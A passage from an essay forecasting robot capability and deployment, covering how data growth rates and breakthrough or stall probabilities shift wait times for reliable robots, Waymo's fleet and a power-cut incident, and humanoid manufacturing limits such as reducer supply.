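| 10-fold | 3.8 years | 4.6 years | 9.5 years | 11.4 years |
| 4-fold | 6.3 years | 7.6 years | 15.8 years | 19.0 years |
| 2-fold | 12.6 years | 15.1 years | 31.7 years | 38.0 years |

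Fourfold growth is close to the pace at which Generalist's collection of human recordings grew, if it grew exponentially. But nobody has shown that useful data, as opposed to hours of recordings, grows that quickly.

Among the factors in the table, the growth rate has the largest effect. Going from tenfold to twofold growth more than triples every wait, whereas the 0.5% floor adds only about a fifth, but a 1% floor would make the target unreachable. The waits are also sensitive to uncertainty in the scaling exponent for unfamiliar conditions, whose 95% interval gives a range from 7 to 16 years with tenfold growth and no floor.

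How long the exponential growth lasts can matter even more than its rate. Suppose useful data grows tenfold a year for two years, after which developers keep adding the same amount each year as they did in the second. They then have 100 times the original data and add 90 times the original amount every year, so reaching 6,300 times takes another 69 years. If the tenfold growth lasts three years instead, the total time falls from 71 years to about nine. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort on whether data collection can keep growing than on estimating the exponent more precisely.

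### Adding a chance of a break in the trend

The worked forecast assumes that robots keep learning in the same way. A much better simulator or a new training method could break the trend, and data growth could stall. A forecaster can include both in the forecast by giving each a probability.

Take the 15.8-year wait for unfamiliar conditions with fourfold growth. Let h be the chance each year of a breakthrough that makes 99% success possible immediately, and let s be the chance that the trend stalls before it gets there. The probability of reaching the target within t years is then

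1 − (1 − h)^t before year 15.8, and
1 − s · (1 − h)^t afterwards.

The values of h and s in this table are invented.

| Assumptions | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, no breakthrough | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% chance of a stall | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 25% chance of a stall, 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough | 23% | 40% | 91% |
| 25% chance of a stall, 10% yearly chance of a breakthrough | 41% | 65% | 97% |

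With a 10% yearly chance of a breakthrough, the 50% date is only 6.6 years away, and the scaling law does not affect it. The scaling law stops affecting the 50% date once the yearly chance exceeds about 4%. A long forecast from trend data can therefore become a guess about breakthroughs without the forecaster noticing. For the 3.8-year wait under familiar conditions, the trend still sets the 50% date even with a 10% yearly chance.

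Past breakthroughs offer little help in choosing h. If a forecaster counted one in the last ten years, the natural estimate of h would be about 10% a year, but the 95% interval would run from below 1% to about 43%. The forecaster would also have to decide what counts as a breakthrough. A method that cut data requirements a hundredfold would be a remarkable advance, but with fourfold annual growth it would bring the date only 3.3 years closer.

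The jump from 0% to 100% in the first row is also unrealistic, because the exponent and the growth rate are both uncertain. A fuller forecast would draw thousands of values for each, calculate a date for every combination, and report the spread of dates.

### From one capable robot to millions

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number he considers tiny compared with the city's total.

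Large fleets can also fail in ways that a demonstration does not reveal. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused its service.

Manufacturing is a further constraint on robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, production would reach about 16 million a year in 2030. They consider the pace unreliable because it starts from a very small base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. For comparison, Brooks says launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, a very high rate for complex hardware. At that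 rate, humanoid production would reach only about 80,000 a year in 2030.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids could be made if a sudden leap in capability created enormous demand at the end of 2027. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. High-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the scarcest component. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer now produced, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for new factories and suppliers, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

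On these numbers, the company head's target of humanoids in 10% of US households looks out of reach. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the target would require about 13 million robots. If annual output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030, factories would build about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years. Even if all of them went to American homes, the total would fall more than 5 million short.

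Robots could eventually speed up their own production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, says the world's robot population most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that the next doublings could take about a year each if AI managed the factories and robots did the physical work. The estimate rests partly on US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced output worth about half the value of its buildings and machines and so could, very roughly, replace them in two years. Robots could speed up production this way only once many capable ones existed, and Forethought also expects that building millions of humanoids would take years.

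Production limits also depend on the design. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers a humanoid needs. Current supplies would then be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Robots for tasks that need only two arms and simple grippers could spread much sooner, since factories made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025.
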